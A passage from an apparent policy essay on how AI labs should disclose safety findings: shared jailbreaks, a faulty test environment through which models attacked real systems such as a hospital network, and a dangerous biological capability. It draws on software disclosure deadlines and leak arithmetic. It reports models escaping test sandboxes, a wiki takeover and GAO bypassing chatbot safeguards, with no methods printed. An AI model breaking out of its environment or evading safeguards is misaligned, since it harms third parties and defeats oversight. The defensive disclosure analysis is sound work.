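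For some knowledge there is hardly any defence to spread. A design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

The three test findings differ in the same way.

| | Would attackers learn it anyway? | Is there a fix? | How fast can the fix spread? | Whom would full details help more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A: shared jailbreak | Probably, since many people are trying | Usually a partial one | Quickly on models that a company hosts; hardly at all on downloaded copies | Attackers until the repairs are in place, then probably defenders |
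| Finding B: faulty test environment | Perhaps, but they would gain little | Yes, disconnect it | Within hours | Defenders |
| Finding C: biological capability | Few could discover it soon | Safeguards on the model, but perhaps no quick defence against a new pathogen | Slowly | Attackers |

Finding B involves an accident, not an attacker, but Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework can also cover accidents. The question is then whether publication makes careless use more or less likely. A warning to disconnect a faulty test environment clearly makes it less likely.

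A description of the repair can also help attackers. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduced Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, and a detector for its output. Filtering Grover's articles through the detector left ones that were harder to detect. Similarly, an attacker with a copy of a lab's new jailbreak filter can keep trying prompts until one passes. A lab should therefore be careful about publishing the filter, even after installing it.

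Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They were mainly considering research on text and voice generators in 2019, when the weakness was often a social habit, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. A lab can retrain a flawed model more easily than it can change people's habits. Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism therefore applies less to finding A than to finding C, where the people at risk are outside the model and hard to protect.

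They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, since every researcher could use it. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" A lab that has found a jailbreak would therefore ask what would happen if every lab published the working prompts for every jailbreak it found.

### Two conditions for gaining time

Keeping a danger quiet is worthwhile only if defenders gain time from it. According to the 2024 proposal for a US clearinghouse, that happens only if hostile people don't yet know that the capability is available, or if they know but can't get access to an AI system that has it.

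With finding A, anyone with an account can already use the vulnerable models, so defenders have time only while few people know of the jailbreak. With finding C, the model is still inside the company. If outsiders learned only that the capability exists, they couldn't use it as long as the lab kept the model's weights secure. But the news might prompt thieves to try to steal the weights.

Access also widens without theft, because open models closely follow the best ones. The second condition may therefore hold for finding C for only a few months after the first model's release. Once anyone can download a model with the dangerous skill, defenders have to hope that nobody notices the skill, even though people constantly test popular open models.

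For dangers from an AI system escaping control, the proposal adds a third condition, that security must be strong enough to contain the system. In finding B, security has already failed. Keeping the fault secret from the contractor's other clients would give them no extra time, because their models can use an open connection without reading about it.

### What a rival learns from the news

A competitor learns from a warning that a capability is within reach. Bostrom observed that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make someone else more likely to succeed in building it. Frontier labs that read the warning could act on it, since they have the staff and computing power and may have lacked only the confidence to commit them.

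Whether a rival would want to build the capability depends on what it is. A lab is unlikely to want a model that helps people make pathogens, but the same skill in biology might also help to design medicines, which the lab could sell. It would have even more reason to want a model that finds flaws in software, because companies would pay to have it check their own systems. A warning meant for a rival's safety team could therefore influence which research the rival funds.

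Fear of falling behind could also spread the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He first vowed to tell no one, but when war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

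Nobody seems to have measured how much warnings spread dangers among AI labs. The effect is probably small when a capability comes from making models larger and training them for longer, because a rival that is already doing both will develop the same capability within months. The warning then mainly gives the rival time to prepare. The effect could be much larger if the capability came from a new training method that the rival hadn't considered.

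The sender can therefore describe what the model can do and leave out how it learned to do it. The 2024 proposal would exclude from reports the model's architecture, training data, training techniques and fine-tuning techniques (the methods for adjusting a model after its main training). The aim was to protect trade secrets and prevent their theft, but the same omissions would keep a warning from showing a competitor how to reproduce the capability. The recipient doesn't need any of this information to test its own model for a biological skill.

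Some risk remains, because the warning still reveals that the capability exists. The risk is worth taking if the rival would otherwise release a similar model without testing it. If the rival is years away from such a model, warning it now does little for safety and may prompt it to pursue the capability.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Each additional recipient is another possible source of a leak. Suppose a warning goes to six recipients, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo. The chance that all six keep it secret is 0.98^6, or about 89%, which leaves about an 11% chance of at least one leak.

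In general, with *n* recipients who each leak with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Number of recipients | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 11% | 26% |
| 40 | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% | 99% |

The values of *p* are illustrative, since labs don't publish how often they leak. At 2%, a lab could reasonably expect a group of six to keep a secret, but not an alliance of 100 companies. At 0.5%, a group of 40 is only somewhat more likely to leak than a group of six at 2%. Choosing careful recipients can therefore matter as much as limiting their number.

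Each new recipient also adds less risk than the one before, because the secret is more likely to have leaked already. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking it, the seventh adds 1.8 percentage points of risk and the 41st adds 0.9. A lab that has told 40 companies does little to protect the secret by refusing to tell one more small developer.

The formula assumes that recipients leak independently, which is doubtful. Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so they can protect their customers. It notified them of a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. ProPublica reported that, according to Microsoft's own analysis, Chinese hackers were exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July, a day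 before the company released a patch.

Microsoft investigated whether one of these companies had leaked the details. The dates fit a leak but don't prove one, because a researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May and others may have been looking for it too. Microsoft had already expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPtech, in 2012 for leaking code that exploited a Windows flaw, according to Cyber Security News.

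Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that, after its investigation, Microsoft limited early access for companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments". About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme. If one law obliges all of them to pass a warning to the same government, they are closer to a single recipient than to 12 independent ones. Treating them as independent, each with a 2% chance of leaking the warning, gives a 22% chance of a leak. The real chance could be far higher if they obey the law, or far lower if the government keeps the secret.

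Leaks can also share a technical cause. If six labs read a warning on one website and a break-in is the only realistic danger, the chance of a leak is the chance of that break-in, however many labs have a password. But each recipient may become less careful as the group grows, because the sender will find it harder to trace a leak. If *p*, each recipient's chance of leaking, rose from 2% to 3% in a group of 40, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 55% to 70%.

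The formula also treats all leaks as equally harmful. A leaked sentence about a problem that is already being fixed may do little harm, but a leaked jailbreak might be usable the same day.

### Should one firm decide alone to publish?

A recipient may also release a secret on purpose, because it believes the public should know. Bostrom and colleagues show that this will happen too often if everyone who could release the information relies on their own judgement, a problem they call the **unilateralist's curse**.

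In their model, several people can each take some action, such as publishing a finding, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of publishing, with some random error. Suppose publishing would do harm. Most of them will probably see this, but the most optimistic one may not, and one person is enough to make the finding public. If each has probability *p* of wrongly thinking that publication would be good, the chance that at least one of *N* people publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as for leaks.

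In one of their examples, the true value of the action is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would mistakenly take the action about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%.

So if a lab has told five rivals about finding A, it should hesitate to publish the prompts just because its own staff think that would do more good than harm. Any of the rivals could have published them too, and if none has, they may have seen a danger that the lab missed. The argument is weaker when only the lab knows, as in finding C. The lab can still misjudge the danger, but there are no informed rivals whose decision not to publish would suggest that it has.

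Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the problem. The people involved can share their evidence and reasoning, each can demand a stronger case for publishing than they would if they alone could publish, or they can leave the decision to a vote or an institution. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms until they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in February 1975.

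A lab could ask a safety institute or an outside specialist to review the details it wants to publish. The reviewer needn't see all of them at first, because sharing the evidence can spread the danger. But the lab shouldn't require every recipient's consent before publishing. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If all six labs had to approve a public warning, the most nervous lab would decide, and the public would hear too little.

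### Secrecy can also hide failures

The model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but a lab may keep quiet because a finding is embarrassing or because customers might leave. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* made this objection about the Pentagon Papers, the secret US government study of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked. Many of the people who could have leaked it were involved in what it revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that leaking was wrong. Similarly, the silence of five labs with the same flaw is poor evidence that warning others would be wrong.

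Bostrom and colleagues discuss Ellsberg themselves and concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm over history. They suggest people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg. The post replies that a general rule of deference would slow progress and that critics of an action should name the specific harm they expect. It accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

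Bostrom had made a related point in 2011, quoting the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so they readily see publication as dangerous. AI labs also have legal and commercial motives for secrecy. OpenAI, for example, didn't cite the risk of helping an attacker among its reasons for not disclosing its models' takeover of a German wiki.

A lab can answer much of this suspicion by disclosing the failure without the method behind it. It can usually say that its safeguards failed, when it found out and whether anyone was harmed, without explaining how to make them fail again. If it wants to withhold more, it should say what kind of detail it is withholding and let an outside expert confirm that the detail is dangerous. It could also ask whether it would call the same detail dangerous if the failure were a competitor's.

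### Deciding what to leave out

In July 2025 Google's computer security team Project Zero began a trial of warnings that contain almost no detail. It announces new flaws about a week after reporting them to the vendor. Willis (2025) explained that a repair often has to pass from one company to another before it reaches users, and that the second company may be slow to adopt it. In early November 2026, the team's *Reporting Transparency* page listed a flaw in Apple's "macOS Frameworks", reported on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027 and no technical information.

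Google Project Zero's early notice is meant to alert other companies that might be affected, and the full details normally follow 30 days after a patch, according to The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week*. SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy* reported only a prediction that the policy would have no effect on the exploitation of new flaws.

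Such a brief notice may do more to help people find a flaw in an AI model than one in macOS. Finding a flaw in an operating system takes skill and time, whereas anyone can type prompts into a chatbot. If a lab announced a jailbreak for questions about a particular poison, thousands of people might start looking for it that evening. The public version should therefore omit the subject of the questions.

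For each detail in a warning, the sender can ask whether recipients need it to check their own models and whether an outsider could use it to do harm. The sender can share needed, harmless details with everyone and withhold harmful ones that no recipient needs. The difficult details are both needed and harmful, as a working jailbreak prompt may be.

A description that is too vague for an attacker to use may still be enough for a developer to find the problem. The developer can run thousands of tests without having its account suspended, search its records of past conversations, and measure how often its model refuses a type of request. It mostly loses this advantage with open models, because an attacker can download one and test it just as freely.

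A notice for finding A could have three levels of detail.

| Level | Who receives it | Sample wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | "We have found a weakness in safeguards that may affect other developers' models. Developers can contact our security team for advice. Our next update is on [date]." | The subject, the method and the names of affected models |
| 2 | Security staff at any developer that may be exposed | "The weakness concerns [category of request]. Repeat your existing tests for this category under [general condition]. If your model refuses fewer than [figure] of the requests, please treat it as affected and apply [temporary protection]." | Any prompt that causes the failure |
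| 3 | Named specialists who can't confirm the problem from level 2 | "[Trusted tester] can run our test prompts on your model and tell you how many succeeded. If you need the prompts to make a repair, [named person] may examine them at [secure location]." | The model's harmful answers and anything about how we trained it |

At level 3, a developer can learn that its model is vulnerable before anyone on its staff sees the jailbreak. The developer has to give the tester access to the model, and it may prefer the tester to be a safety institute rather than a competitor.

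After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft similarly reduced what it shares with Chinese companies in its programme. They used to receive code that demonstrated a flaw. They now get "a more general written description" at the same time as the patch, Windows Central reported. The change limits what they can leak, but they no longer get a head start on protecting their customers.

For finding B, the lab can put nearly everything in level 1, including the contractor's name, the dates and what to look for in old test records, but it should leave out any unrepaired weakness in the systems that its model entered. For finding C, level 1 could contain only the advice that developers should complete their safety tests before giving more staff access to a new model. Level 2 could include the type of biology test and the score that caused concern, but not the questions or the model's answers.

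Before sending a level 2 notice, the sender can test it on a colleague who is good at breaking safeguards but hasn't seen the finding, and on another who has access to an affected model's test records. The notice contains too much if the first colleague rebuilds the jailbreak within a few hours, and too little if the second can't tell that the model is affected.

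## Which channel fits which finding, and in what order?

Once a lab has a notice that will help engineers more than attackers, it has to decide who gets it first. The three channels do well on different criteria.

| | Open publication | Private briefing | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Anyone who notices it, including companies the lab has never heard of | Only developers that the lab or its industry group knows | Possibly every developer in the country, if officials pass the warning on |
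| Speed | A day for a short notice, weeks for a full account | Hours, if the labs settled contacts and terms in advance | Hours to file a report, then days or longer before rivals hear |
| Usefulness | Good if the details are harmless, otherwise limited | Good, because the sender can include a test and answer questions | Potentially very good, since an institute may be able to test a rival's unreleased model |
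| Containment | None | Good in a small group, poor in a large one | Good, unless the government wants to exploit the danger |
| Proof of receipt | None | A named person can confirm | The body can confirm that it has the report, but may not say whom it told |

### Could one channel be enough?

Publication is the best candidate for the default because it doesn't depend on an official forwarding the warning or the lab guessing correctly who is exposed. In July 2026, a short notice from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its records, and it found three incidents. But a lab can't take a publication back. If the lab reveals too much about finding A, the jailbreak that works on several companies' models, attackers may use the jailbreak before anyone has installed a protection. For finding C, the biological capability, there may be no protection.

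A private briefing gives the people who can repair a flaw time to do it before others find out, and the sender can phone to check that they understood. The difficulty is choosing whom to brief. Google's Project Zero tells the company that has to make the repair, but by default it does not share its reports with other organisations that the flaw affects, because sharing under embargo had raised the risk of leaks, slowed repairs and led to inconsistent decisions about whom to include (Project Zero, 2019). These problems are a good reason not to brief companies that can only wait for someone else's repair, but a weaker reason not to brief rival labs, which have their own models to fix.

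A clearinghouse could work better than publication or direct notification, because officials may know which unreleased models share the danger and can ask hospitals or power companies to prepare. But no government body is required to warn a lab's rivals, and the American one is struggling. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

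### Warn privately, report, then publish

A lab can use all three channels, in an order that lets each make up for the others' gaps.

1. On day 0, the lab tells the developers that can fix the problem and, the same day, a clearinghouse or safety institute.
2. In the first week, it follows up with anyone who hasn't answered and adds exposed developers it missed.
3. By a date that it set on day 0, it publishes.

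Day 0 is when the lab has enough evidence to justify a warning, which may be long before it finishes investigating. The lab sends the private and official messages together so that neither delays the other. The main rivals will then know even if officials do nothing. If the lab's list was incomplete, officials may warn some of the developers it missed, and publication should reach more of them.

The lab should set the publication date at the start because everyone who knows about the finding will later have a reason to ask for more time. It can write a notice with three levels of detail and publish only the first.

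### How long computer security waits

Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the coordination centre publishes a vulnerability 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, even if no repair exists. A vendor therefore gains no time by ignoring the centre's messages.

Until November 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would publish 90 days after its report whether or not the vendor had fixed the flaw, and would shorten that period in two steps. Three days later, Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other people's software, announced a similar cut, and its new timetable is in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

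| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | Anthropic, for software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 45 days | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| What may shorten it | Attackers are using the flaw, or the threat is especially serious | Attackers are using the flaw (normally seven days); others have published it; the vendor asks | Attackers are using the flaw (seven days); the vendor releases a repair |
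| What may extend it | The repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system | Rare exceptions, such as some hardware flaws | The vendor is close to a repair (14 days); the repair is exceptionally complex |

The deadlines are getting shorter because AI has made software flaws harder to keep secret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reported that separate finders were discovering the same flaws more often. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw in an online shop in April and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. Anand also used a language model to turn a published repair into a working attack in half an hour. Project Zero dropped its extra 30 days for installing repairs because attackers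 can now turn repairs into attacks so quickly.

Deadlines seem to make vendors act. Before Project Zero adopted its 90-day rule, its researchers had let vendors choose the timetable for more than a decade, and many repairs took over six months. As of July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws reported under the rule before the deadline. These are Project Zero's own figures, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons, but the difference is large.

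A deadline can also be too short. Vendors told Project Zero that cutting it immediately might lead some of them to accept missing every deadline and stop trying. They also worried that they would fix flaws with a deadline before more dangerous flaws without one. Project Zero is phasing in its change partly for these reasons.

### Why an AI flaw may need a different clock

Some repairs to AI models are faster than software repairs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can put a new filter in front of it without waiting for customers to install anything. Removing the weakness from the model may take much longer, because the company may have to retrain it and check that it hasn't become worse at something else. The software policies don't set a time for retraining. Their closest provision is the extra time they allow for changes to technical standards or to critical infrastructure.

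A lab warning its rivals should therefore base the deadline on how long it takes to put a temporary protection in place, which for finding A might be 30 days or less. A rival that needs three months to retrain its model can ask the lab to keep certain details out of the publication until the retraining is done, so the lab doesn't need to postpone the whole notice.

Some dangers have no fix, including finding C and any weakness in copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A lab that waited for a fix before publishing might wait forever. When the deadline arrives, the lab can say that the danger exists and what developers should test for, and withhold the method for as long as publishing it would mainly help attackers.

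Anthropic thinks more severe flaws should have shorter deadlines. Project Zero disagrees, and Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity has no effect on how likely attackers are to find it. With AI findings, a grave danger is a reason to warn other developers sooner but to give the public the details later, which neither position accounts for. The lab therefore needs separate dates for warning developers and publishing the method.

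### Findings A, B and C, day by day

The dates in this table are adapted from the software policies and are matters of judgement. A lab could defend 45 days for finding A, for instance, but would struggle to defend six months.

| | Finding A: shared jailbreak | Finding B: faulty test environment | Finding C: biological capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Security teams at every developer that may be exposed get a description and a way to test for it; a safety institute also gets the prompts | The lab phones the contractor, its known clients and the owners of the systems that its model entered; it reports to the government and posts a public notice | A safety institute gets the evidence; a biosecurity specialist at each of the few labs that may be close learns what to test for |
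| First week | The lab chases replies, adds developers it missed, and tells the public that a weakness exists without naming the subject | The lab checks that clients have disconnected and publishes what to look for in old test records | The institute repeats the test and helps decide who else needs to know |
| Deadline | Day 30: a public account of the weakness and the protection, without working prompts | Day 7: a fuller public account, even if the investigation continues | Day 30: a warning to all developers that may soon have the capability; day 90, or the model's release if sooner: a public notice without the method |

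### Finding A: repair first, then explain

A lab that confirms the jailbreak can try it on its rivals' public models the same day and write to the companies whose models are vulnerable. It should also write to developers, including small ones, whose models it couldn't test, because their customers are exposed too.

Suppose one rival doesn't reply. The lab phones on Wednesday and tries a senior executive on Friday. Anthropic's software policy is to wait 15 days before bringing in an outside coordinator, but a week seems long enough here because anyone with a chatbot account can use a jailbreak. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says that when a vendor has gone silent, finders can give it notice and publish, or ask CERT/CC for help in reaching it. The lab can do both, starting with the request for help. If CERT/CC declines a case about an AI model, the Frontier Model Forum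 or a safety institute may have a contact. On day 30 the lab publishes anyway, having told the silent rival the date, since otherwise any company could block publication by ignoring the warning.

If the government does nothing with finding A, the developers the lab wrote to are no worse off. But the lab loses the institute's help in finding other vulnerable models, especially ones abroad, so it should write to more developers itself.

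A leak would matter much more. In spring 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with the companies that distribute Linux so they could prepare repairs for a flaw called Dirty Frag. The Decoder reported that people who had independently found the same type of flaw published it within hours, when no distributor had a repair ready. Microsoft confirmed that attackers were using it within a day. A lab should therefore write its public notice on day 0 and be ready to send it at any time. If the jailbreak leaks, the lab should immediately send every developer the test and the temporary protection. It shouldn't publicly confirm which of the circulating prompts works, because many of them probably won't.

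A government audit shows that a public account can be informative without giving away the method. In covert tests in spring 2026, GAO, the congressional watchdog, got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, each in less than 12 hours. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that GAO withheld its prompts and methods and included written responses from all four companies. GAO dated the report 16 October but didn't release it publicly until 18 November.

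The audit was less useful as a warning to other developers. An engineer at a fifth company can't tell from it whether one method worked on all four models and so might work on theirs. Other developers could have received a private message with a test months before the public report.

### Finding B: tell everyone today

Finding B is that a contractor's faulty test environment lets models attack real systems. Keeping this secret would achieve little, so the lab should post a notice on day 0.

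Anthropic was slower than this in July. If it had posted two paragraphs on the Friday it identified its incidents, other clients could have spent the weekend checking their records.

The contractor may fairly object that a mistaken public accusation could ruin it, so the lab should phone it first, give it a few hours to respond, and describe only what the lab saw in its own records. But the lab shouldn't wait until both companies agree on who was at fault, which might take weeks.

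If a client doesn't answer, the lab can ask the contractor to close that client's connection, which the contractor may be able to do without the client's help. If the government does nothing, the clients still have the notice. A leak hardly matters, since nothing is secret after a day. The seven-day deadline applies to the fuller account and comes from the rule for software flaws that attackers are already using. It would be much too long for the first notice.

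### Finding C: a small circle and an official

Finding C calls for nearly the opposite approach. The model is still inside the company, so a public notice would protect few people and could encourage others to build the same capability or steal the model. The lab's own staff may also be unable to judge how dangerous the capability is. A safety institute with biologists can repeat the test, and other officials can alert companies that make DNA to order.

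The lab should still tell a few rivals itself on day 0. It can choose them based on their latest public models, and the institute can correct the list if it has access to unreleased models. The lab should send the warning to one specialist at each company and leave out when it will release its own model. If a rival proposes that both labs delay, the lab should decline and decide on its own, since even the Schiff-Banks bill would require them to notify the Justice Department before agreeing.

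On day 30, the developer also warns other developers, including makers of open models, because some of them may be only about four months behind.

If a rival ignores the warning, publishing the details would endanger the public without making the rival any more careful. The lab should ask the institute to call, then try someone more senior. If it has good reason to think the rival is about to release a dangerous model anyway, it should go to officials who have the power to intervene.

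The worst case for finding C is that the government does nothing, because the plan relies on it to act. A lab could give a named official three working days to confirm that someone is examining the evidence. If no one confirms, the lab should try another body, such as a national laboratory or the UK's institute, once its lawyers have checked that export rules permit it. The lab should still send developers the day-30 warning. It would have to do so without an official's second opinion, so it should pay an outside biosecurity expert to check the wording.

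If the news leaks, the lab can acknowledge that it is investigating a capability and refuse to discuss the method. A false denial would make its later warnings less credible. The lab should tighten security around the model's weights and send the day-30 warning at once, because the remaining developers will see the same news reports.

### When one channel gets in the way of another

One channel can discourage labs from using another. The Frontier Model Forum warned that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if sharing information exposes them to reporting duties. A lab that would otherwise tell its rivals about a near miss might keep quiet if its lawyers think the message will trigger a 72-hour reporting deadline.

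Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, though, that clock depends on what the developer knows, so sharing a warning wouldn't create the duty. The message would be evidence of when the developer knew, but that poses little risk to a developer that reports to the government on day 0.

The recipient may have more to fear. Suppose a lab warns a rival about finding B, and the rival searches its records and discovers that its own model broke into a hospital's network. The rival may have a legal duty to report something it would otherwise never have noticed, so its lawyers might prefer that it not be warned. Lawmakers could reduce this reluctance by promising that a company won't be penalized for reporting late if it reports promptly after a warning. They should still require the report, because otherwise labs could warn each other privately while the government remained uninformed.

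Private notification can also interfere with publication, when a firm cites a private briefing as its reason not to publish. Confidentiality terms can in fact prevent it from publishing. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, at first could not tell anyone outside the programme about the flaws they found. According to Quartz (2026), which relayed a Reuters report, Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026 so that partners could share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure standards. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* noted that financial regulators had been pressing in private for findings to be shared beyond such a closed group.

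The Frontier Model Forum's agreement may cause a similar difficulty, because none of the nine purposes for which members may use shared information clearly covers warning a non-member. A member that received finding A might therefore hesitate to warn a small developer with the same weakness. The sender can avoid this by stating in the warning when and to whom recipients may pass it on. The sender should also refuse any confidentiality terms that would stop it from telling the government or publishing by the deadline.

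### Is this too much work for a small firm?

The duty requires reasonable steps, and what is reasonable depends partly on the firm's resources. A start-up with 12 employees has no overnight security desk and may have no lawyer. It could still write one page with the test attached, send it to the security addresses of the companies it thinks are exposed, copy in a safety institute, and post a short notice on the deadline. That might take one person a day or two. The start-up could also ask a larger lab or a coordinator to handle the follow-up, as long as it checks that the follow-up was done.

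The work of handling warnings is a more serious problem. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, said of Project Zero's new deadlines that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of repairs for only 629 of the flaws, about 12%. Some of the reports were probably recent, and Anthropic may not have heard about every repair, but many maintainers can't keep up.

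Warnings between AI labs will probably be much rarer, since few flaws are both serious and likely to affect several companies. But a small developer could still receive three urgent warnings in a month and have only one engineer to handle them. The sender should include a temporary protection that the engineer can install the same day, as Anthropic tries to do with software fixes. If a small company only adapts another developer's model, the sender can save it most of the work by also warning that developer and asking it to pass on the fix.

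### Does the finder control the clock?

The lab that makes a finding chooses when day 0 is, who hears first and when the public finds out. It could time a publication to spoil a rival's launch. It could also keep extending an embargo because its own model isn't fixed yet, which is a particular risk with finding A.

Even a finder with a clear policy may miss its own publication deadline. When Anthropic shortened its deadlines in November, it acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed its existing 90-day limit without publication, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. Anthropic may well have been right not to expose users of unpatched software. But it made that decision itself, and outsiders who didn't know about the delay could hardly have objected to it.

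Project Zero has been stricter. By July 2025 it had extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases, and it doesn't normally give other Google teams early access to its reports on software that Google uses. Its newest policy removes most of the remaining discretion. The team will still track whether a vendor has fixed a flaw, but that won't affect the publication date.

AI labs can't copy this completely, because some findings need a human decision about which details are safe to release. But they can publish their deadlines before they have a finding, and tell an outsider the date of each warning on day 0. Any extension should require a written reason that the outsider accepts, and it should apply to the finder's own repairs on the same terms as everyone else's. If the deadline falls in the week of a rival's launch, the outsider can confirm that the lab set it a month earlier.

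If the finder had no control over the publication date, someone else would have to set it. Recipients could delay for as long as publication would embarrass them, much as software vendors did before there were disclosure deadlines. A government coordinator would be a better choice if it were obliged to release each warning on time. Until such a coordinator exists, the finder has to set the date, and its rivals should be able to see the rule it used.
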